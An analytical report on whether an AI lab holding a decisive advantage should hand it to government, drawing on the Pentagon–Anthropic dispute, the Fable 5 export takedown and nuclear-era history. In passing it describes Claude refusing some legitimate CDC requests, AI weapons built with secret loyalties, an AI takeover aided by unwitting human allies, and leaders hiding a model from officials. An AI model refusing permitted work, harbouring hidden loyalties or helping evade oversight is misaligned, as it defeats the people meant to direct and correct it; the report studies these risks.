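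Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. A president who seized an AI lab without a new law would therefore have a weak or, at best, uncertain case.

But *Youngstown* would protect a lab less well than it protected the steel companies. Truman held the mills for about eight weeks before the Court ruled, and then gave them back. If federal agents held a lab's weights for eight weeks, they could copy them. A court could order the government to delete the copies, but it would struggle to verify the deletion and couldn't undo whatever officials had already done with the model.

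A frightened Congress could also authorise a seizure within days. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The government would have to compensate the owners, but it could take control before the price was settled.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows how the government responded to one lab's refusal. Before the dispute, the two had worked together closely. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had a top-secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance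 of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance laws didn't anticipate what AI can do. When they met on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

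Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might carry out sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

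Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others had begun to stop using Anthropic's technology.

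Hegseth used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again, on nearly every claim, on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Lin also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

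Lin struck down the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and one designation. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the measures violated the separation of powers, and she accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make important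 operations fail.

The evidence in Lin's case partly answers that concern. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. But the model can still refuse requests by itself. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to buy from another supplier, but it hardly justifies stopping an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its accounting.

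Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because rulings in favour of the executive had not survived in three major cases since 2018.

By then the Pentagon had ordered its departments to remove Claude within 180 days, a deadline that fell around the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that classified work was still being moved. A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir is a military supplier, so he had some reason to say the change had gone smoothly. Anthropic kept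 its two restrictions, but said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

The government did a lot of damage to Anthropic without taking control of anything. It could drop the company because Google, OpenAI and xAI were willing to replace it. If nobody could replace a lab, the government would have more reason to carry out its other threat and compel the lab to cooperate.

A government might also bargain with the lab. In April, weeks after the ban, Anthropic offered the government its new model Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using the model. Being the only supplier of such a model helped Anthropic even with a government that had officially called it a security risk.

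Anthropic never had the veto over military operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking. Its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, and it couldn't switch off the working model the military already had. But it could refuse to supply the next model. It would matter far more if a lab with a decisive advantage refused, because the next model would be the source of that advantage.

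The dispute is poor evidence of what would happen if a lab could resist by force. Anthropic fought in court and offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Courts may be too slow to matter if a lab has that kind of power. The Washington case took 200 days from filing to judgment, longer than many of the leads labs have had over each other.

### The takedown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

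In June, the government acted much faster. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards to limit its use for hacking. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around those safeguards. On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios.

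The order was an export control. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in California. The order therefore covered foreigners everywhere. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that these included some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not formally cover.

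Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. The Cairo Review says that Anthropic considered the problem limited and not serious enough to justify such broad restrictions, and that the government gave no specifics publicly.

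Negotiations ended the dispute. In late June, the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although Trump's order that month had rejected any requirement for approval. According to GovConWire, Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including giving it access to models before release. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* calls the result a "fragile truce".

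This is good evidence that the American government can stop a lab from selling a model, and will do so on much weaker grounds than a threat to the state's survival. Officials acted over a single flaw in one product, and got lasting concessions from Anthropic in under three weeks without a new law or a court ruling. Sobhan reported that around the same time they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

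But officials knew about the flaw because Anthropic had given the model to outsiders, who tested it. Nobody outside a lab would test a model that the lab used in secret. The process was also improvised. Amazon went to the Treasury because Bessent already knew about Mythos from plans for big banks to use it. The Cairo Review concludes that it remained unclear who had authority to decide on a release. A warning about a secret model might reach someone who didn't understand it or didn't know whom to call.

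The order also let Anthropic keep the models. By the company's account, the government restricted foreigners' access but didn't ask for the weights. Losing customers hurts a company that needs revenue, but it would hardly matter to leaders who planned to use a model themselves.

Anthropic also switched the models off itself. If it had refused, officials could have ordered its cloud suppliers to disconnect it, or sent agents to the data centres. Those steps would almost certainly have worked against Anthropic in June 2026. They might not work against a lab with a decisive advantage if it had its own machines and power supply, or could threaten something the government feared more than the model.

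### China

A Chinese lab's leaders would have less choice. The Communist Party and the state can already learn what a lab is doing and influence it through party channels, security reviews, the registration of models, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review therefore calls China's approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to formally seize its labs.

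China's best labs depend on talented engineers, private investment and openness to foreign research, and they might fall behind if bureaucrats ran them. That gives Beijing a reason to let companies run their own business while they are catching up, but no reason to let a founder keep power over the state. A Chinese lab with a decisive advantage could remain independent only by hiding it from a government that has far more access to its offices, staff and machines than Washington has to those of American labs.

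### Whether a government would act in time

Noah Smith thinks no state would let a rival more powerful than itself emerge, and this view has a lot of support. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that AI's abilities will become harder to ignore as they grow, and that security officials will probably notice before politicians do. It also argues that if the whole government were determined to act, a lab in its territory could evade it only if AI progress were very fast. Officials' quick response in June supports this view.

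The record with earlier technologies is mixed, however. According to the same post, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and missiles somewhat, but tried and failed to control cryptography. Like cryptography, AI is software that anyone can copy. But training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a programmer with a laptop.

Even a government that wanted to step in might not manage it. It would have to notice the model, believe the evidence, agree on what to do, and then succeed in doing it. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 95% each, it is about 81%. These figures are illustrative, but agreement was a problem in 2026, when some agencies were adopting Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*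 (Curi, 2026) described the administration as still not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

The Cairo Review predicts instead that control would grow in stages. The government would first demand information, then require its permission for some uses, and then bring labs into secret military work and steer their computing power. It would consider nationalisation only if all this failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a Chinese breakthrough, military dependence on AI, or a big training run that officials learned about too late. This gradual course seems the most likely if AI improves over several years. Officials would be inside the leading lab before it had a decisive advantage, and its leaders would be negotiating the details of government control.

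If progress is sudden, a lab's ordinary lead could become decisive between two visits by officials. The government might then find out only when the lab first uses its advantage, or it might attempt the kind of hasty takeover that MacAskill and Hadshar predict.

A lab's leaders can influence whether the government leaves the decision to them, because they largely decide what officials hear. The government's best chance to intervene comes while the lab still rents its machines and buys its electricity from other companies. Leaders who told officials about the model at that point would give up much of their freedom to decide alone, so those who wanted to keep that freedom would have to hide the model until the government could no longer stop them.

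## Whether a transfer to government would make the power accountable

Handing a lab's model to government might not make the power accountable, even if the lab's leaders told officials about it while the government could still stop them. A government answers to voters, courts and a legislature, but those checks depend on people who can refuse to cooperate with a ruler, and the model could replace those people.

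### What makes a government answer to its people

Ball (2026) argued in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on his OpenAI team's blog, that political power has always rested on human labour. Soldiers and police apply a state's force, officials administer it, and taxpayers pay for both. If enough of them stop cooperating, the state stops working, so rulers have had to bargain with them.

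AI could end each kind of dependence. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers and police, AI systems could run most of the bureaucracy, and the state could draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages. Ball concludes that people could keep voting and still lose any real say.

The best argument for a transfer is that voters can remove a bad government, but AI could seriously weaken that check. A president who loses an election loses power because soldiers and officials start taking orders from the winner on inauguration day. If AI systems do the work of those soldiers and officials and keep obeying the old president, the vote may change nothing.

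The three kinds of dependence might not end at the same time. A country might automate its tax offices years before it had robots that could police a city. A ruler who still needed soldiers would have to bargain, though perhaps only with the generals.

Ball doubts that written rules alone would help, and borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for limits on power that exist only on paper. He wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone could easily harm millions of people would be unbalanced too. He also wants an AI system's high-stakes actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

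Ball works for a lab, so he has an interest in arguing against too much state power over AI, although he applies the same reasoning to companies. The bigger problem is that nothing can balance a decisive strategic advantage once somebody has one, so his remedy has to be in place before then.

### An advantage abroad is also an advantage at home

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence to protect democracy from China. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the winner could defeat any foreign military. But they argue that the few people directing the system would then also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, whether they worked for a company or the national security establishment. Democracy would survive only if those people were willing and able to preserve it.

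Racing makes this worse, because the developers would have to work quickly and in secret, without asking the public. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack the project before it succeeded, and that its makers might lose control of the AI. They think both countries would prefer not to race if each could verify that the other was holding back.

Not every weapon that gives a government power abroad also gives it power at home. A nuclear missile deters an enemy but is almost useless to a president who wants to arrest the opposition. However, surveillance, hacking and drones that can pick out individuals work at least as well at home as abroad.

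Seizing power at home may also take much less force, so an advantage far too small to dominate China might be enough to take over the US government. Most of a government's domestic opponents have no army, and Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups notes that a few battalions have been enough to seize power when they could stop other forces from intervening.

Katzke and Futerman want any such AI to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, but they suspect that no effective limits may be possible, in which case the best outcome would be "enlightened despotism". Their argument applies just as strongly to a lab that keeps the model, so it gives the lab's leaders no reason to prefer themselves to the government.

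### One project or several

A government could take over one lab or merge all of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. It is by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the coups report.

| | In favour of one project | In favour of several | Their verdict on one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | It has no Western rival to beat | Regulation could slow them all, and rivals also compete to look safe | Probably less racing, but perhaps not much less |
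| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down | China might pool its own chips in response, and one project would be more bureaucratic | Unclear |
| Concentration of power | Rules could make it share its models and accept outside checks | Rivals can expose one another and have to sell good models to keep customers | More concentrated, by a little or a lot |
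| Security | It has fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them | Each is a less tempting target, and the government could protect them all | Unclear |

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. There is only one president, so the government would be more closely tied to a single project than to any one of five. Rules could limit a single project, but officials can drop a rule more easily than a company can escape its competitors. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to explaining what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

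They were very uncertain, and thought that a good design mattered more than the number of projects. They wrote that they might be wrong if security required a single project, if regulation failed to slow a race between companies, or if China couldn't speed up in response. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher has more reason to want one careful project.

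One reader replied that every extra project is another chance to build an uncontrollable AI, and that one such AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building one, the risk is 5% with one project and about 26% with six. A co-author answered that a single responsible lab might also save the others, for example by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it. The co-author later guessed that two projects were better than either one or six.

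Another reply concerned security. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the spy's efforts are more thinly spread, and the chance falls to 33% for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

Even if each of several projects is harder to steal from than a single project would be, a spy may be more likely to get a model from at least one of them.

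All this assumes that the number of projects is still undecided. Once a lab has a decisive advantage, only one project matters, whether or not the lab transfers it to government. Until the lab uses that advantage, the company controls the model, while the government controls the army, the police and the tax office. A transfer would put all of them under one president unless the law divides them.

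AI labs could also gain influence over government. In a Council on Foreign Relations (2026) survey of 350 experts, 75% expected non-state organisations to gain leverage over the state, and many feared that AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

Hadshar and Davidson would rather prevent a decisive advantage than decide who should receive it. They suggest outside oversight, cheap public access to models nearly as good as the best, and a rule requiring the leading lab to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Rivals would then never be more than a factor of ten behind in effective computing power, however fast AI was improving. They think such measures could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well. But a tenfold gap could still matter a great deal, and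 the rule is useless if the lab can hide its best model.

### What governments could do to prevent a coup

Forethought's coups report says that heads of state, as well as lab leaders, could exploit loyal AI workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best models. It therefore recommends that governments limit themselves. Both the legislature and the executive should have their own technical experts, and nobody should use the government's AI to benefit a political party.

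Their most important advice is that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to ensure this is to keep the existing chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can use a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let the weapons act as one large force only after several people approve the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

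The authors also want people to be able to switch the weapons off remotely without the AI's cooperation. More speculatively, they suggest barring autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. If people rebelled, the government would then have to rely on human soldiers, who could refuse to fight them.

The military should also buy its AI from several suppliers, in case one of them has built in a secret loyalty. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having done so. If one supplier provides all the weapons, the risk of a coup by this route is 5%. If three independent suppliers each provide a third, and a coup needs two-thirds of the weapons, the risk is

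3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

But if a third of the weapons is enough, the risk rises to about 14%, because any one of the three suppliers could succeed. Having several suppliers helps only if the loyal weapons can defeat the disloyal ones. It also doesn't help if all three suppliers use the same lab's AI to build them, so Forethought wants the AI to come from different projects too.

A government that had just received a decisive advantage would find this advice hard to follow. Other labs' models would be much weaker, so it would have to choose between accepting worse weapons and relying on one source. Projects of similar ability could monitor one another's systems, but weaker projects could not reliably monitor one that was far ahead.

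Someone also has to decide what the rules mean. AI systems could be trained to obey the law as a court interprets it, but if they deferred to the court completely, its judges could seize power themselves. Today, if a supreme court claimed command of the army without any basis, the army would probably ignore it. Forethought has no complete solution, but recommends testing the rules on a huge number of strange cases before relying on them.

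Forethought would avoid a single national project unless other dangers made one necessary. In that case, it would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and would want several companies to sell access to the models. It would also want legislative committees and courts to oversee the project, ideally alongside allied governments.

### One lab, two transfers

Whether a transfer would make the power accountable depends largely on which part of government receives it and on what terms. A lab's leaders could hand their model, its computers and the authority to direct the lab's engineers to a small White House office whose director the president can dismiss at any time. Or they could hand them to a commission that Congress has created by law.

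Five commissioners each hold a cryptographic key. The Senate has confirmed them from lists supplied by both parties. The machines run only tasks that at least four commissioners have approved, and each approval lasts a week. Outside auditors have their own copy of the records, which no commissioner can alter, and they report to members of both parties in Congress.

Now suppose the president wants the model to search the private messages of opposition politicians, supposedly to find foreign spies.

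| | President's office | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The president, the director and a few engineers | All five commissioners beforehand; the auditors and members of both parties within a day |
| Who can stop it | The president, or engineers whom the office can't replace | Any two commissioners; a court, if someone sues |
| How it could be undone | A new president, or a law passed over the president's veto | Approval lapses after a week; the commission's own powers lapse after three years unless Congress renews them |

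If a White House office used the model to search politicians' messages, it could have results by the evening. Congress could hold hearings if it found out, but it would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and take the model away. The politicians could sue only if they learned of the search. The next president would inherit the model, and perhaps the messages too.

The commission's main advantage is that the search stops unless people keep agreeing to continue it. In the president's office, the search continues until someone intervenes, which busy or frightened people often fail to do.

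Suppose a president acting alone would wrongly approve 10% of harmful uses and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones, and each of five commissioners would make errors at the same rates. If the commissioners' errors are independent, requiring four of the five to approve would let through about 0.05% of harmful uses and block about 8% of good ones. Requiring all five would block 41% of good ones. Allowing one refusal would therefore let the commission approve many more good uses while still stopping nearly all harmful ones.

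These figures depend on the commissioners' independence. If the president could dismiss them at will and appoint loyal replacements, five keys would protect the public little better than one. The president would also still command the soldiers guarding the building, and could order them to seize the machines while the model was running and its weights were unencrypted. Ball's warning about parchment applies here, so the commission would need to exist while soldiers and engineers could still refuse such an order.

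Neither arrangement could undo the search, because officials would remember what they had read even if a court ordered them to delete the messages. But the commission's records would show who had approved the search, so Congress could remove those officials and the victims could sue. That makes the commission accountable by the earlier definition, whereas the president's office is accountable mainly to the president.

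The lab's leaders could arrange a transfer to the president's office with a few phone calls, but a transfer to a commission would need an act of Congress. In a crisis, they would therefore probably deal with the president's office, particularly since officials improvised their response even to the much smaller problem of June 2026. The leaders could demand that the White House return the model if Congress hadn't created a commission within six months, but nobody could enforce that demand against a president who already had the model.

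### Whom the public trusts

A transfer would have a better claim to legitimacy if the public wanted it. Several polls have come close to asking whether it does. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked Americans who should run increasingly capable AI systems. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers who should decide whether to build them. Anthropic (2026) surveyed people on which institutions they trust to make decisions about AI. In *AI Toplines* (2026), AIPI asked voters to choose between company-led and government-led standards. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) concerns the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

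| Poll | Sample and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" first, then multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations; AI companies fourth |
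| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, 1 November–11 December 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| ITIF | 1,976 US adults, 25 February 2026 | Whether to use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45% opposed, 35% in favour |
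| AIPI | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | "Which approach would you prefer?" | Government-led safety standards 62%, company-led 24% |

Few people want AI companies to decide alone, but support for the government varies with the question and the alternatives. In AIPI's poll, where companies were the only other choice, the government won easily with 62%. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, national regulators came second, behind international scientific organisations but ahead of independent ones. In Anthropic's poll, the federal government came far behind independent experts. AIPI asked only about setting safety standards and checking that companies meet them, so leaders who handed a model to the government couldn't cite the 62% as a mandate.

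Sargent and colleagues asked the most relevant question, because it is about operating the systems. They treat "none of the above" as no opinion, though some people who chose it may have trusted nobody on the list. More than half of those who chose a substantive option picked some kind of partnership, even though most of the sample thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

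According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest share of any country surveyed, and the global average was 54%.

Trust in government to regulate AI also seems to depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026 under a Republican president, found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states, compared with 47% of Republicans. Many people apparently distrust those now running the federal government but still want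 it to have authority over AI. A commission with fixed terms and members from both parties would suit them better than a president's office.

People who distrust companies may still want them to be able to refuse the government. In ITIF's poll, 53% would let AI companies restrict how the military uses their technology, for example in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% thought companies must give the military full access. In AIPI's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question left open who should control it.

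## What past holders of an advantage did, and what players do in simulations

No company has ever been able to defeat every government, but the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It did not give up this monopoly or use it to dominate the world.

### The only country with the bomb

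Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes the harshest option as threatening the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack, and carrying it out if necessary, to destroy its ability to build a bomb. The game theorist John von Neumann supported this, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did at times. A gentler option was to use the monopoly to create a world government that would stop anyone else from making the bomb.

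In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only once a system of international control was working. Under the plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and no country could have vetoed its own punishment for breaking the rules.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Stalin could also see that America's allies would outvote him, as Dialogue Review notes. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it was never carried out. Meanwhile, the Americans kept making bombs and tested one at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after Baruch's speech.

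A lab's leaders could easily end up in the same position. They might sincerely offer to share control if others first accepted inspections and stopped their own projects. They would give up nothing until someone accepted the offer, and if the others refused, they might keep the advantage.

Coercion was less tempting than it sounds, partly because the United States had so few bombs. According to declassified figures, it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. A reader of KatjaGrace's guide to Bostrom's book pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might not have crippled it, and it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. So the American lead may never have been decisive.

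American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. About two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. Lab leaders who believe their lead will last only a few months would feel much more pressure to act.

The monopoly is one case, which is very little to go on. Suppose you began with no idea how often the holder of such an advantage refrains from using it, and treated every frequency as equally likely. After seeing one holder refrain, you should put the chance that the next one will at

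(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3

instead of the 1/2 you started with. And that assumes that a lab resembles the United States of 1945, which it doesn't. As KatjaGrace remarked in the same discussion, the United States might have come to dominate the world through an attack, but it would have been hard for any small group of Americans to do so.

### Why an organisation might hold back

Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a group of people would. His reasons also help in comparing a country with a small lab, though he wasn't making that comparison.

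One is aversion to risk. Most people wouldn't bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it. Economists often describe such caution by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. Take a gamble that doubles what you have if you win and costs you 90% of it if you lose. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would accept if the chance of winning were above 47%. A cautious person of the kind economists describe would need

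p × ln 2 > (1 − p) × ln 10

which means a chance above about 77%.

The United States in 1945 was rich, safe and newly victorious, so it had plenty to lose from another war. The leaders of a lab also have plenty to lose, including their fortunes and their freedom. But if they expect a reckless rival to cause a catastrophe next year, doing nothing no longer looks safe, and even a cautious leader may prefer to gamble. Technology founders have also usually taken bigger risks than most people would.

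Internal division is another reason. Dialogue Review gives the example of a movement with 60% support that could push aside the other 40%. Its members have to consider that a faction of them might then turn on the rest. If 60% of the winners excluded the others, only 36% of the original population would still share power, and after another round about 22%. Anyone who isn't sure of being in the last group therefore has a reason to oppose pushing aside the first 40%.

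A lab's employees and directors would have that worry too. But leaders who could replace their staff with obedient models would have far fewer factions to manage than President Truman did.

People also follow rules that don't depend on what they stand to gain. Truman had to work with Congress, the armed forces and allied governments, any of which could obstruct a war, and many officials thought a surprise attack was simply wrong. NSC 68, a strategy paper written for the National Security Council in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would be "repugnant to many Americans". Companies have procedures too, but most of them concern money and product launches, and few companies have needed a rule about conquest.

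Finally, a nuclear attack would have been terrible. Dialogue Review mentions the human and moral harm of bombing 20 Soviet cities, as well as the expense and the likely loss of public support. It then describes a hypothetical country that could easily and safely disarm every other one without killing anybody. Most of the moral objections that restrained Americans in the 1940s were to mass killing, so they would have less force against a bloodless takeover by software. This is the biggest reason to doubt that American restraint would carry over to a lab.

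### The scientists who built the bomb

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had far less say in its use than the government did. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, had assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. In 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, paid for it, and owned everything it made.

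By the spring of 1945, with Germany defeated, some Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago were objecting to using the bomb on Japan without warning. In June a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate it first in an uninhabited place. Four leading physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

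In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists:

| How to use the bomb | Share of those polled |
|---|---|
| In whatever way was militarily most effective | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 46% |
| A demonstration in the United States before Japanese observers | 26% |
| A public demonstration, but no military use | 11% |
| Not at all, and keep it secret | 2% |

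Szilard then got 69 others to join him in petitioning Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that had been made public in detail. The petition went through Army channels, and Truman didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

The scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak publicly and Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy. They helped defeat a bill they thought gave the military too much power, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. But in 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them within months.

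Lab leaders are in a stronger position than Szilard was, because their companies own the models and the government can't yet build equivalents. If they transferred the weights and the engineers, they would be roughly where he was in July 1945, with expert opinions but no control. The scientists had the most influence before the law was written, which is another reason for a lab to settle the terms before a transfer.

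### Conquerors and coup leaders

Smaller groups have been less restrained than the United States was. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's guide, one reader cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a decisive advantage, since Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with only a few hundred men. Others objected that disease did much of the damage and that the invaders had huge numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take over would also have human allies, who might not realise whom they were helping.

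Cortés's dealings with his own government are more relevant here. He sailed for Mexico in 1519 after the governor of Cuba tried to remove him from command. His men founded a town, whose council appointed him to lead them in the king's name, and he sent the king treasure. The king made him governor of the conquered land in 1522, but soon sent officials to take over the administration, and sent a viceroy in 1535.

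So Cortés seized the advantage without permission and then acknowledged the king's authority, on terms that left him in charge for a while. He had strong reasons to acknowledge it, because he needed ships and reinforcements, and royal approval to keep his own men loyal. A lab might make a similar bargain if it still needed chips, electricity and customers, but it would have less reason to if it could supply itself.

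Coup leaders are closer to the worst case, and political scientists have records of hundreds of coups. *Coups and Democracy* (Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, 2014) found that the great majority of successful coups during the Cold War installed rulers who lasted, while most of those after 1991 led to competitive elections within five years.

Marinov and Goemans attribute the change to outside pressure. Once the Cold War was over, Western governments no longer needed friendly dictators and could make aid depend on elections. The countries that relied most on Western aid were the first to hold them. People who had seized power gave way when somebody could punish them for staying, and they don't seem to have become more public-spirited. Nobody could punish the holder of a decisive strategic advantage that way.

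Holding an election doesn't always mean giving up power either. Brice Oligui Nguema, who led Gabon's 2023 coup, ran for president in April 2025 and won more than 90% of the vote. In *Are Coups Good for Democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues (2016) found that coups against autocracies sometimes led to democracy but more often to a new dictatorship, and that governments' violence against their citizens tended to rise.

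Coup leaders are an unrepresentative group because they have already shown that they will take power by force. A lab's leaders might get a decisive advantage by accident, or while trying to stop someone worse from getting one. The coup data are therefore better evidence about what makes people give power back than about how many people would take it.

### An experiment on power

Experiments avoid that problem by giving power to people who didn't seek it. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), people played games for real money in which a leader set the payouts for themselves and their followers, who couldn't do anything about it. The leader could benefit the group, or take more for themselves and leave the group as a whole worse off.

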